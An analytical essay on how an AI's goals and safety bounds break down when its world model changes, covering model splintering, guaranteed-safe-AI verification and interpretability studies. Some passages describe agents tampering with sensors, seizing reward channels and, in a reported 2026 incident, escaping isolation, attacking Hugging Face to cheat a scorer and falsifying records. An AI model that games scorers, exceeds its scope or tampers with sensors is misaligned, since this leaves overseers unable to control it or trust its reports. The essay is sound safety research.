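In the yard and alarm examples, every new state had an obvious counterpart in the old model. De Blanc's agent, which has to hold a region at a particular temperature, loses these obvious counterparts when it replaces classical physics with quantum physics. A classical state gives the position and velocity of every atom. The temperature T follows from the atoms' average kinetic energy, which is (3/2)kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant. But no quantum state gives an atom both an exact position and an exact velocity, so no function can find the classical arrangement of atoms in a quantum state. The agent could still define a function between the two models by arbitrarily assigning a classical state to each quantum state.

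De Blanc lets φ return probabilities over old states, but this only partly helps. The best-known candidate, the Wigner function, assigns a number to each combination of position and velocity, and it gives the correct distribution for each separately. But for many quantum states, some of the numbers are negative, so they can't be probabilities. Smoothing can remove the negative values, but it also changes the distribution of velocities and therefore the kinetic energy.

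The agent could ignore individual states and keep the old formula, since average kinetic energy has a meaning in both theories. That fails for a different reason. Atoms held in a small space keep some kinetic energy even at absolute zero. Take a simple model of a diamond, based on one by Einstein, in which all the atoms vibrate at the same frequency. If the true temperature is T, the classical formula gives

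θ(1/2 + 1/(e^(θ/T) − 1)),

where θ is about 1,320 kelvin for diamond. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the result is 676 kelvin, and at absolute zero it is still 660. Under this translation, the agent could never violate the bound "never let the diamond cool below 250 kelvin", however cold the diamond became.

Physicists have a better definition of temperature, 1/T = dS/dE, where E is the system's energy and S is its entropy, which measures how many microscopic states are available to it. This definition doesn't mention atoms, agrees with thermometers at equilibrium and reproduces the classical formula for an ordinary gas. The agent could adopt it without mapping any quantum state to a classical one. So a single concept can have a good counterpart even if whole states do not.

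Even this definition does not settle how to word the bound. Some systems, such as the nuclear spins in a crystal, have a maximum energy. Near that maximum, adding energy reduces the entropy, so T is negative. But heat flows from a system at negative temperature to any system at positive temperature, so the first is hotter. The bounds "keep T below 400 kelvin" and "never let it get hotter than something at 400 kelvin" are equivalent for a classical gas, but only the second forbids negative temperatures.

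### Model splintering

The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong calls breakdowns like these "model splintering". Armstrong and Gorman define it as the breakdown of a world model's features and concepts in the transition to another world model. They call it value splintering or reward splintering when this makes a goal invalid.

A goal can splinter in this sense even if its formula still works. Armstrong and Gorman give the example of attainable utility preservation, a method that discourages an agent from changing how well it could achieve various other goals. This limits the agent's power and side effects in typical situations, but in more general ones the agent can preserve attainable utility, as formally defined, without limiting either. They add that one could equally say the concepts stay the same and only the correlation between them breaks.

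The AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) contains a simpler example. An AI receives rewards for images of people. The smiling people have "happy" written across their images, and the others have "sad". Once the AI can edit the text, it can produce an unsmiling face with "happy" written on it. The old images do not settle whether the reward was for the smile or the word.

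Armstrong describes a model M by its features F, environments E and probabilities Q. Features are quantities such as pressure and temperature. Environments are the combinations of feature values that the model covers, and Q gives the probability of some features given others. This description doesn't require actions or time steps, so it applies to physical theories as well as to Markov decision processes.

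A new model M\* = (F\*, E\*, Q\*) is a refinement of M if some map q meets two conditions:

- q sends part of E\*, called E₀\*, to the old environments, and reaches every one of them.
- When q translates the new model's probabilities into the old environments, they are at least as good as Q by some standard of accuracy and simplicity.

Thus q is a refinement map that may leave some new environments without a counterpart. For example, the ideal gas law treats all gases alike, while the van der Waals equation accounts for the volume of the molecules, which differs between gases. A litre of gas at a given temperature and pressure could now be a litre of nitrogen or a litre of oxygen, and q maps both to the same old environment.

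A refactoring of a reward function R is a reward function R\* on the new model with

R\*(e) = R(q(e)) for every e in E₀\*.

R\* is the pulled-back reward wherever q is defined, and can take any value elsewhere. Armstrong calls a refactoring natural if it is also simple, and says that the refinement splinters R if there is no unique natural refactoring. Splintering therefore includes both a goal with several good translations, such as the bound on the cart and its load, and a goal with none. A designer who remembers what the bound was for can choose between good translations. If there are none, people have to make a new decision.

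The order in which an AI makes discoveries can affect whether it notices that its goal has splintered. Suppose its goal is to count red objects, and in training every red object is a cube. If the AI sees only colours when it moves to a place with red eggs, it goes on counting red objects, and learning about shapes later doesn't change this. If it learns about shapes during training, it has two candidate goals, counting red objects and counting cubes, which give different counts once it meets a red egg. Armstrong therefore wants an AI to compare each new model directly with its model of the training environment, not just with the previous model.

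Armstrong says in slides on the formalism that it handles changes of environment well. He finds its account of transitions between models harder to understand, because the category-theory version does not integrate features well or include improvements to a model.

*Reward splintering for AI design* proposes a test that an AI could run. The AI considers many reward functions r and gives each a weight f(r), which is higher if r is simple and fits the labelled data. Let m(r) be the most that the AI could expect to earn by maximizing r. The AI then computes

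Σ f(r) m(r) − m(Σ f(r) r).

The first term allows a different plan for each reward function, and the second requires one plan for the weighted mixture. The result is zero if a single plan is best for every reward function.

In the alarm example, suppose the AI loses 100 points for exceeding its limit, and gives a weight of ½ each to counting alarms and counting detectors. Its best plan earns 26 points if it counts alarms and 10 if it counts detectors. Its best plan for the mixture is to switch off two whole alarms, which satisfies both rules and earns 10. The test result is therefore ½ × 26 + ½ × 10 − 10 = 8. Before the AI could switch detectors separately, it could earn at most 10 under either rule, so the result was 0. The discovery therefore raises the result, but only if the AI has thought of counting detectors.

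### More detail and wider surroundings

*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* divides changes of granularity into three kinds by difficulty. In the easiest kind, a bridge law connects a term in one theory to terms in the other. The molecular theory of heat supplies such a law for temperature, and φ follows from that law.

Multiple realizability means that many different fine states correspond to one coarse state. For instance, humans and chimpanzees can both be in pain although their brains differ. The thesis argues that simple bridge laws are not enough in such cases. φ can still exist when the relation is many-to-one. For example, 16 of the 32 possible patterns of five detectors all count as the alarm being on. But φ is hard to find when no short rule covers all the cases.

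The thesis considers incommensurable theories the hardest kind. It takes the idea from the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who argued that a new general theory can replace the old theory's concepts entirely. Newton's concept of mass has at least two successors in relativity: rest mass, which doesn't depend on speed, and relativistic mass, which does. At the speed of the Earth in its orbit, they differ by about five parts in a billion, so a limit on a spacecraft's mass would have practically the same effect under either. At about 87% of the speed of light, relativistic mass is twice rest mass, so the effect of the limit would depend on which one it referred to.

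The thesis puts changes of context in a separate category, because the surroundings change while the level of detail stays the same. In its variation on de Blanc's corridor, an agent can move only left and right along the second row of a four-by-four grid, and its goal is to reach the right end. The top row then gains a fifth square. The old squares map to themselves, but the rightmost square in the grid is now the new one, which the agent can't reach. The agent has to decide whether "the right end" meant the end of its own row or the end of the grid.

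Bounds that depend on the size of the world are especially sensitive to such changes. Suppose the limit on the alarms had been 20% instead of two. If the AI learns that its building belongs to a campus with 1,000 alarms, the limit allows it to switch off 200, including all ten in its own building. The thesis has a similar example, in which an AI drives people to work to improve the economy, then learns about the rest of the universe and concludes that its work has almost no effect.

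The thesis suggests that an AI could simulate both contexts and keep the model under which it better achieves its goal. This test suits a language program that discovers punctuation, because its text then resembles human writing more closely. But it is a poor test for a bound, because it would favour the more permissive reading. The AI saves more power with a limit of 200 alarms than with a limit of two.

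### Nearest counterparts and new decisions

When a concept has no exact equivalent in a new model, an agent can look for the nearest one. *Reward splintering as reverse of interpretability* describes the aim as getting an algorithm to follow a person's simple model of what it should do, even if its underlying behaviour is complicated. If the algorithm must depart from that model, it should do so with as little complexity, distortion or manipulation as possible.

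The history of physics offers some support for this approach. Successful theories usually reproduce their predecessors' results wherever those worked, as relativity does for mass at ordinary speeds. People who learned quantum mechanics still wanted warm rooms. If every candidate leads to the same verdict in all the situations the agent will face, it doesn't matter which one is nearest. An agent that gave up a goal whenever its theory of physics changed would also be of little use.

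But the agent needs some measure of nearness, and different measures can give very different results. One example in the thesis is an AI from a time when people believed that witches caused disease. Its goal is to reduce disease by eliminating witches, but it eventually finds that eliminating them has no effect. The nearest match for "witch" in its new model could be bacteria and viruses, which play the causal role witches were thought to play, or the innocent people who used to be called witches. Anyone who knows why the goal existed would choose the pathogens, but that reason is not part of the concept "witch".

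*Reward splintering for AI design* recommends asking why people value a concept. If smiles stop being a reliable sign of happiness, the AI should follow the inner feeling, because that is what people care about. The AI can also apply people's more general preferences, such as consistency, simplicity and respect for the individual. This method is reasonable when people agree about the reasons, as they would about the temperature of a room.

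The same essay explains why the choice is not always factual. A scientist may decide that "happiness" works better as a descriptive term if it excludes people who can't form new memories. If an AI with the goal of increasing happiness adopted that definition, it could freely sacrifice those people's happiness to other goals. A category that improves predictions may still exclude someone who deserves protection, so descriptions and goals need different standards.

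Bounds that protect people raise this problem. The thesis describes a health-care AI that defines human beings by their DNA, body parts and normal ranges of height, weight and temperature. This definition may work well until patients have artificial limbs and computer chips in their brains. The AI could measure how closely such a patient resembles the people in its old model, but the bound "never harm a human being" should still protect the patient if the resemblance falls below some threshold. Some past societies did not count slaves as persons. An AI that kept to the nearest equivalent of their concept would have preserved the exclusion, which people had to reject on moral grounds.

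## Designs that avoid inferring the map

To keep an agent from mistranslating its goal, designers could avoid relying on it to infer the right translation. They could write the goal in terms that every model shares, keep the agent in one ontology permanently, require it to satisfy the goal under every candidate map, or have people check each new model before the agent acts on it.

### Goals about signals

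A goal defined only on sensor readings and motor commands survives a change of model without a map φ between the old and new models. De Blanc gives the example of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, which always tries to maximize the numbers arriving on its reward channel. Engineers can apply the same principle in practical systems by defining the goal only on sensor readings and motor commands and requiring every revised model to keep those variables.

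This works best for bounds on what the agent itself does. Suppose the engineers had given the cart the bound "send only the command 'stay'" instead of "never in Street". When the agent discovers "unhitch-and-send", the bound doesn't allow the new action, so both the cart and the load remain in the yard. A list of forbidden commands protects less, since "never send 'move'" still lets the load out. But a list of allowed commands also rules out everything useful that the agent might learn to do, and here the cart never moves.

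Signals are a poorer substitute for outcomes because an agent can manipulate them. *Ontology identification* describes an AIXI with a webcam and the goal of seeing pictures of diamonds. AIXI could achieve this by building another agent that seizes the webcam and shows it such pictures. De Blanc objects to this kind of manipulation, and a bound can lead to it too. An agent that wants to use the street can satisfy "the position sensor never reads 'street'" by taking the sensor off the cart.

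Even without tampering, the cart's sensor can't detect that the load has separated. When the engineers mounted the sensor on the cart, they in effect chose φ(x, y) = x, possibly without noticing, before anyone knew that the cart and the load could separate. The agent doesn't have to infer the map only because the engineers had already chosen it.

A comment on *A sketch of a value learning sovereign* mentions that designers could also avoid the problem by defining everything in terms of human behaviour. For instance, an agent could always do what a particular person would do in its place. The designers then don't have to define "diamond" or "street", but the person must understand the situation about as well as the agent does and do the translating.

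### One ontology for good

Suppose the designers write both the goal and the prior (the agent's probabilities before it sees any evidence) in a single ontology. The agent can't consider a hypothesis outside that ontology, so it never abandons it, and its utility function always applies. If the prior is expressive enough, the agent explains surprising observations using the old objects, like the AI that attributed quantum experiments to an enormous computer made of atoms. Otherwise, the agent becomes increasingly confused.

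Because of such confusion, whether the agent in De Blanc's corridor thinks a bound permits the middle location can depend on the direction it came from. Suppose the bound is "stay within the first two locations", and the agent keeps its four-location model but allows a 1% chance that any move fails. It starts at the left end of the real, five-location corridor and moves right twice, to the middle. Its sensors read "neither", so it is 99% sure that it is at old location 3, which the bound forbids. If it had made two moves from the right end instead, it would be 99% sure that it was at old location 2, which the bound permits. The agent also has to explain why crossing the corridor always takes four moves. Under its model, that requires exactly one failed move in the middle, which has a probability of about 2%. Ten such crossings in a row would have a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁷.

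An agent with a more expressive prior avoids this confusion but may still pursue the wrong thing. *Ontology identification* compares two diamond-makers. One can believe only in worlds made of basic atoms. The other can believe in quarks, but its utility function gives every world made of quarks the same value. The two behave identically, because both act only for the sake of worlds that contain basic carbon atoms. A fixed ontology can thus lead to the same behaviour as an unresolved ontological crisis.

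Designers might do better to specify a fixed language for describing worlds instead of a list of objects. *Ontology identification* suggests dynamic Bayesian networks, which represent how variables influence one another over time. Such a network has an identifiable "cause of a picture of a diamond", whereas an arbitrary program that predicts the webcam's output may not have one. If the language suits the world, the best hypothesis may already contain a category for diamond. The approach could fail if the most natural way to describe the world in that language is to simulate some other program. Even if it succeeds, someone must work out which category is diamond.

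As a compromise, the agent could predict with any model it likes but assign value only in its original terms. It would then need φ to translate each prediction into those terms.

### Obeying every candidate map

An agent that can't choose between candidate maps could follow a cautious rule and treat a state as forbidden if any map forbids it. In the earlier example of k features that have always moved together, each map that respects the old actions permits half of the 2^k states, but the cautious rule permits only the state in which everything is in the yard. For k = 10, a single known map permits 512 of the 1,024 states, and the cautious rule permits 1.

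Reducing the number of maps does not necessarily help. The ten maps that follow a single feature together forbid every state except one, so removing all the other candidates from the 2^511 would not permit any more states. Ruling out whole features helps more. If the engineers confirm that the bound concerns only the cart, the load or both, the agent can ignore the other eight features and enter 256 states, a quarter of the total.

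The cautious rule sacrifices less than these fractions suggest. All candidate maps agree on the old states, so a plan that stays within the old states and satisfied the old bound is still allowed. In the alarm example, an AI that limits both alarms and detectors can still earn the 10 points it could earn before its discovery, and gives up only the extra 16. That loss is usually reasonable when the bound protects people.

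*Implications of automated ontology identification* argues that some safety requirement is necessary, because without one even random answers would count as a solution. But in some cases the cautious rule permits nothing. Suppose the bound is "keep the diamond between 250 and 400 kelvin", and the agent still considers the classical formula for temperature a candidate. That formula never gives less than 660 kelvin for diamond, so no state satisfies the bound under every candidate. The rule also offers no protection if the right map is missing from the set, as it would be for an AI that never thought of counting detectors. Someone must still choose a set that contains the correct map, which is an easier form of the same inference as finding the map itself.

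*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a more extreme version. It ranks ways of modelling the world by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The highest level uses no world model and requires the specification to hold in every possible world. An agent that met this standard would not need to know which ontology was correct. But the paper notes that without a world model, one can verify only relations between a system's inputs and outputs. A bound that holds in every possible world is therefore another bound on signals, with the same limitations.

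A less restrictive agent could stop and ask a person when its candidate maps disagree. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could search for cases where two proposed specifications differ, which would let people answer some of the agent's questions in advance. With ten features, the maps disagree on 1,022 of the 1,024 states, so an agent that explored freely would ask often at first.

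The agent would also have to know whom to ask. *Ontology identification* points out that if the goal defines programmers as things made of carbon atoms, an agent that finds only quantum fields may not recognize any programmers. The designers could tell it to accept answers from a particular keyboard, but an agent that would benefit from a permissive answer might then find a way to type one itself.

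Stopping is not always safe either. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, where it would be unsafe to disable the controller while the car is moving. They propose a backup system that brings the car to a safe state and needs a smaller specification and weaker assumptions about its surroundings. The backup still needs a definition of "safe", but "stationary at the side of the road" is more likely to survive a change of ontology than a full account of good driving.

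### World models that people inspect

The main proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has three parts. A world model describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the AI's output against both. The verifier might produce a proof that the AI always meets the specification, or an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. Since the verifier must approve any output, the AI can't act on a model nobody has checked. When the world model changes, people can inspect the new one, restate the specification in its terms and require a new proof. *Ontology identification* similarly warns that programmers who inspect an AI's model may need to inspect it again after each change of ontology.

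This procedure would detect the gap in the fence before the cart reached it, because the proof would fail as soon as the gap appeared in the model. The meaning of "Street" is not in doubt in this example.

Someone still has to supply a map where the meaning is in doubt. One of the highest levels in Dalrymple and colleagues' ranking uses world models that are provably "sound abstractions" of the laws of physics. Under their definition, an abstraction relation assigns a set of abstract states to each physical state, and the abstract model must allow for what the physical one does. This resembles the simulation condition, with probabilities added and a φ that may return several coarse states. A proof would show that a given relation is sound, but not that its "Street" is the one the engineers meant.

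The specification needs a map too. One option in the paper is to write it as a logical formula that uses neural networks to connect human concepts to physical states. Those networks are learned refinement maps, and Dalrymple and colleagues describe them as uninterpreted. They also consider specifications written by hand, where people do the translation themselves.

Dalrymple and colleagues would also monitor the AI while it runs and switch to the backup if observations contradicted the world model. But a monitor can test only what the model predicts. The cart's sensor readings, for example, would still match the old model after the load had left. Yu (2026) argues more generally in *Towards Safe World Models* that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety, because errors can also enter through observation, memory, evaluation or feedback.

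The guarantee also weakens over time. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably satisfies the specification for n steps in the model will do so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues.

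Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. The second reply supports the claim that accurate models can exist, but not that people could read them. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that models of human behaviour may have to trade accuracy for interpretability. They propose to keep such models readable by listing a set of possible behaviours and verifying the specification for each.

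Another objection is that nobody knows how to formalize concepts like harm, and that an AI may exploit the gap between a measurable proxy and the concept it stands for. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal goal of some kind. This is a good defence against rival proposals with the same problem, but it does not show how to close the gap between proxy and concept.

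*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent build a symbolic abstraction while it refines its predictive model, so that verification can continue as it learns. Such an agent would maintain a map throughout, which is more promising than reconstructing one after a crisis, when the old and new models have already diverged. However, when a refinement splits one symbol into two, someone must still decide which one the bound applies to.

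Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple originally directed at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest attempt discussed here to put these ideas into practice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that he cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research because leading AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the capabilities the programme needed would soon arrive without it. He chose to expand the programme's verification tools instead.

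The programme's aims have also changed. In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that the programme originally aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifiable "gatekeeper", but that she now considers timely international agreement on this less likely. The programme, which ends in 2027, has moved £18 million from machine learning to tools and will focus first on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it is funding teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, under explicit assumptions about possible attacks.

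This work has a good precedent in HACMS, an earlier American defence programme that Ammann cites, whose formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But the map is easiest to obtain in software, because engineers can write a program to fit its specification. Success there would show that AI can greatly reduce the work of producing proofs, but not that anyone can translate a goal into an ontology that an AI discovered for itself.

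Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully. The programme is therefore developing tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. People would still have to decide each case, and every new model could raise more cases.

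## What trained AI systems show

Every method for finding φ described so far starts from two models whose states someone can list, but a trained neural network does not come with such a list. If it has a model of the world, researchers have to recover it from the network's behavior or internal activations. Their experiments provide evidence on whether learned systems have a coherent model to map from, and whether simple maps connect one system's concepts to another's. In the incidents of 2026, agents exceeded their limits in practice, though a changed ontology is only one possible cause.

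### What competence implies

Richens and colleagues prove that a sufficiently capable agent must contain a world model. Their agent accepts goals made of steps, such as "reach A, then B, then C". The depth n is the largest number of steps in a goal, and δ is a failure rate: on every goal up to depth n, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Anyone who can observe its choices can then estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

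√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which option it pursues. For the delivery robot, one option might be to get through the sticking laboratory door on at most 80 of 100 tries, and the other to get through on more than 80. A competent robot pursues the more likely option, so we can estimate how often the door opens by varying the number 80 and finding where the robot's choice switches. If P = 0.9, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.045 of the true value.

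The bound is much less informative about rare events. With the same n and δ, an event of probability 0.001 has an error bound of about 0.005, so the agent may act as if the event could never happen. Richens and colleagues accept that agents need not learn such rare transitions. An example would be the cart slipping through a gap in a fence once in a thousand passes.

The researchers also ran an experiment in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about any of them. The researchers still recovered the transition probabilities from these agents with a low average error, which fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the depth of goals the agents had learned to achieve.

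An agent that cares only about the next step is an exception, because its choices can be optimal without revealing anything about the probabilities. The proof also assumes that the agent observes the whole state, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result. The procedure recovers how the environment really behaves, not the model the agent uses. Recovering the agent's own model requires assuming that its behaviour is nearly optimal according to that model.

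The main limitation for the ontological-crisis problem is that the researchers supply the states, S. They write the goals in terms of S and get back probabilities over S. A robot that follows instructions about both rooms and floor squares would yield one model in terms of rooms and another in terms of floor squares, and the theorem doesn't identify which model the robot's own bound is written in.

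This kind of competence also doesn't require the agent to know how things that change together affect each other. For example, a robot can plan every delivery correctly without knowing whether the cart pulls the load or the load pushes the cart. According to Richens and colleagues, the robot needs this causal knowledge to adapt to changes in its environment, such as a broken hitch.

### Good predictions without coherent states

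A network's predictions can obey the rules of its world even when it has learned almost nothing about that world, so checking them against the rules is a weak test of its world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop disks into seven columns until all of them are full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

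Two stricter tests compare the continuations a network allows after different sequences of moves. In the compression test, the network should allow the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. In the distinction test, the sequences lead to different states, and a continuation that is valid from only one of those states should be allowed only after the sequence that leads there. A network that passes both tests behaves as if a function mapped each sequence to a state and only that state determined what could follow.

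Researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between points in Manhattan, whose street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with altered street lengths, and a third from random walks. Between 96% and 99% of the routes they produced were valid when there were no detours. The researchers then added detours by sometimes replacing a transformer's chosen turn with a random legal one and letting it continue.

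| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression (1 is perfect) | Distinction recall (1 is perfect) | Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

The researchers also reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk network's directions. The map contained nonexistent flyovers and streets with impossible orientations. Adding errors at the same rate to directions from the true map gave a much more accurate reconstruction, so occasional errors don't explain these features.

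These results are consistent with the theorem, which applies to agents that are competent at a wide range of goals. It does not cover a network that fails on 92% of trips when one turn in ten is a detour. The network trained on random walks copes with detours and also comes closest to a coherent map. The same pattern appeared in the board game Othello, where a network trained on artificially generated games did well on both tests and one trained on championship games did poorly. Together, the theorem and the experiments suggest that coherence depends more on the variety of tasks than on the accuracy of predictions.

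Vafa and colleagues also gave seating puzzles to language models. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on compression. The best compression score was 0.53, for Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters. Both models are old, so the scores don't show how current ones would do. The tests also need a threshold for how probable a continuation must be before it counts as allowed. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) introduces a method without sensitive thresholds of this kind. It also cites mixed earlier findings. Some researchers found that networks trained on chess games had consistent models of the board, while others found that an Othello network's model was fragmented.

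In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a trained network separately on small synthetic datasets in which the right answer depended only on the state, then observed how it extended the answers to other inputs. This resembles teaching an agent a bound by example. If people label one route into the laboratory "forbidden", they expect the agent to apply the label to every other route that ends there.

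Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict planetary orbits from 10 million simulated sequences. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that described its predictions. They found a different formula in each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. In one sample, the force depended on a planet's mass but not on its distance from the sun. When they searched the predictions of a model given the true masses, positions and velocities, they found Newton's law every time.

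The result shows that near-perfect prediction doesn't guarantee that a network has the concepts a person would use to write a goal. The network may still have had a coherent model of orbits. Kepler's laws describe planetary orbits accurately without referring to force, so a network that had learned something like his ellipses could also do badly on a question about force. The architecture matters too, since earlier researchers recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network that had his laws of motion built into it.

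Another experiment used a row of up to five positions, much like de Blanc's corridor. Every network's top prediction was a legal move. But with five positions, on a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored only 0.48 for treating histories that end in the same position alike and 0.68 for separating different positions. Networks of every type tended to merge positions that allow the same next moves. In the corridor, those are the middle three, where the agent can go either way. The bound "stay within the first two locations" depends on distinguishing the second position from the third and fourth.

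The networks merged states in Othello as well. When the researchers fine-tuned one to draw the board, it often misplaced pieces but still drew a board with the correct set of legal moves, so it had kept the information its training task required. A goal bound may depend on a distinction that was not needed for prediction. In that case, the old model contains no reliable version of the bound for φ to translate.

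### What different models have in common

Different models might be untidy in the same way, which would make translating between them easier. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, they converge toward a shared statistical representation of the world, despite differences in architecture, data and type of input. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to.

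The evidence that models' representations converge depends on how one measures similarity. A local measure takes each input, such as a photograph, finds the inputs that each model places closest to it, and counts how many appear on both lists. A global measure compares the whole pattern of similarities among all the inputs. Because either score can be high by chance, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffled the data to see what unrelated representations would score. These chance scores rose with a network's width and depth. Correcting for this removed most of the convergence in the global measures. The models' lists of neighbours still overlapped more than chance would predict, but the distances between neighbours did not match.

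This correction is disputed. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and keep the best score, so a pair of 12-layer models has 144 chances to match. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting for this selection can be enough to remove the growth in the global score. They conclude that global convergence is an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so differences between their scores are hard to interpret.

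Agreement on neighbours may be enough for a new model to recognise a street, because the model groups street scenes together. It gives less support to a bound that depends on degree, such as one that permits anything within a certain distance of a known safe example. If the new model lists the same neighbours in the same order but doubles some of the distances, the bound will exclude cases it used to permit. Halving them will let in cases that were previously too far away.

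Another difficulty is that flexible comparisons can find a match between almost any two things, as Sutter's experiments on untrained networks showed. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) warns that convergence can be nearly trivial on a small sample even when only linear maps are allowed. For example, if 1,000 inputs produce linearly independent activations in a layer with 4,000 neurons, a linear map can be chosen to turn those activations into any 1,000 vectors. Two representations can also match on one set of inputs and differ on another, as the two maps for the cart and its load did.

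*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly cautions that some of the measured agreement may come from spurious correlations. It suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis would address how models use their representations in tasks.

Translation is a more demanding test than a similarity score because the translated representation has to work in the other model. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to translate between text-embedding models, which represent each text as a list of numbers. Their method needed no text that both models had processed. It matched the overall shapes of the two sets of lists, somewhat as de Blanc's procedure matches the structure of two world models, and the translations preserved enough information to infer what the original documents were about. This is good evidence that a map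 can be learned without labels when two models describe similar material. But a translation that is accurate for most documents can still fail on the rare ones that a bound was meant to exclude.

### When a larger dictionary does not subdivide a smaller one

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of "features" and describes each of a network's activation patterns as a combination of a few of them. Researchers choose the dictionary's size, so they can compare a coarse description of a network with a finer one.

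If a larger dictionary only divided the entries of a smaller one, the relation between them would be a refinement map. Researchers see something like this, which they call feature splitting. For example, one feature for mathematical text may become separate features for algebra and geometry. Each new feature then belongs to one old feature, so a rule about mathematics carries over to both new features.

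*A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes a less orderly change. Suppose one feature responds to words that begin with S, and a larger dictionary adds a feature for the word "short". Both should respond to "short". But training rewards descriptions that use few features, and the dictionary can use one feature instead of two for "short" by building "begins with S" into the feature for that word. If 5 of 100 words beginning with S are "short", separate features produce 105 responses and the merged version produces 100. The general feature then responds to words beginning with S except "short", although its label doesn't include the exception.

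A bound that relied on such a feature would gain the same exception. Suppose an agent must stop whenever its "load in the street" feature activates, and a finer dictionary adds a feature for "chlorine tank in the street". If the new feature absorbs the old one's activation on chlorine tanks, the agent no longer stops for the most dangerous load, and testing it on ordinary loads would not reveal the failure.

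*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) found that larger dictionaries contain both finer versions of old features and features carrying information the smaller dictionary missed. It also found that one feature can combine several concepts, such as a feature for Einstein that broke down into parts including "scientist" and "Germany". A function φ would have to assign this feature to a single old one.

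However, these comparisons change only the dictionary, so they show that the same network can be described in more than one way, not that its concepts have shifted. To study a real shift, researchers compare a model before and after further training. One method is to train a single dictionary on both versions and look for features that only one of them uses. Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the standard way of training such a dictionary could make a feature look new in the chat version when the original model already had it. An apparent change of ontology may therefore be an artifact of how the dictionary was trained.

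### Agents that exceeded their limits in 2026

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test of its models' hacking abilities attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to examine about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

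OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that a mistake in the test made impossible. They looked for a way to deceive the automated scorer, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. At least 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications of the record.

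The agents' understanding of their situation changed when they discovered one another, but they could still tell what was outside the scope of their tasks. According to METR, agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and joined anyway, because they thought it would help the group find a way to cheat and because they tended to help their peers. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board took part. An agent in an ontological crisis would instead have failed to classify the attack as out of scope, or classified it wrongly.

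Isolation failed because the real system had a path from one agent to another, which the engineers' coarse model of the test omitted. A missing step like this can invalidate a safety argument even if no agent revises its goal.

Reward seeking explains much of the rest, since the agents concentrated on the scorer. But it doesn't explain why some agents risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the others, at least if each agent sought only its own reward. The faulty tasks explain why many agents started looking for a way to cheat, but not why they continued after recognising that they had gone out of bounds. Unclear scope is the weakest explanation for the behaviour of the agents that recognised this. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

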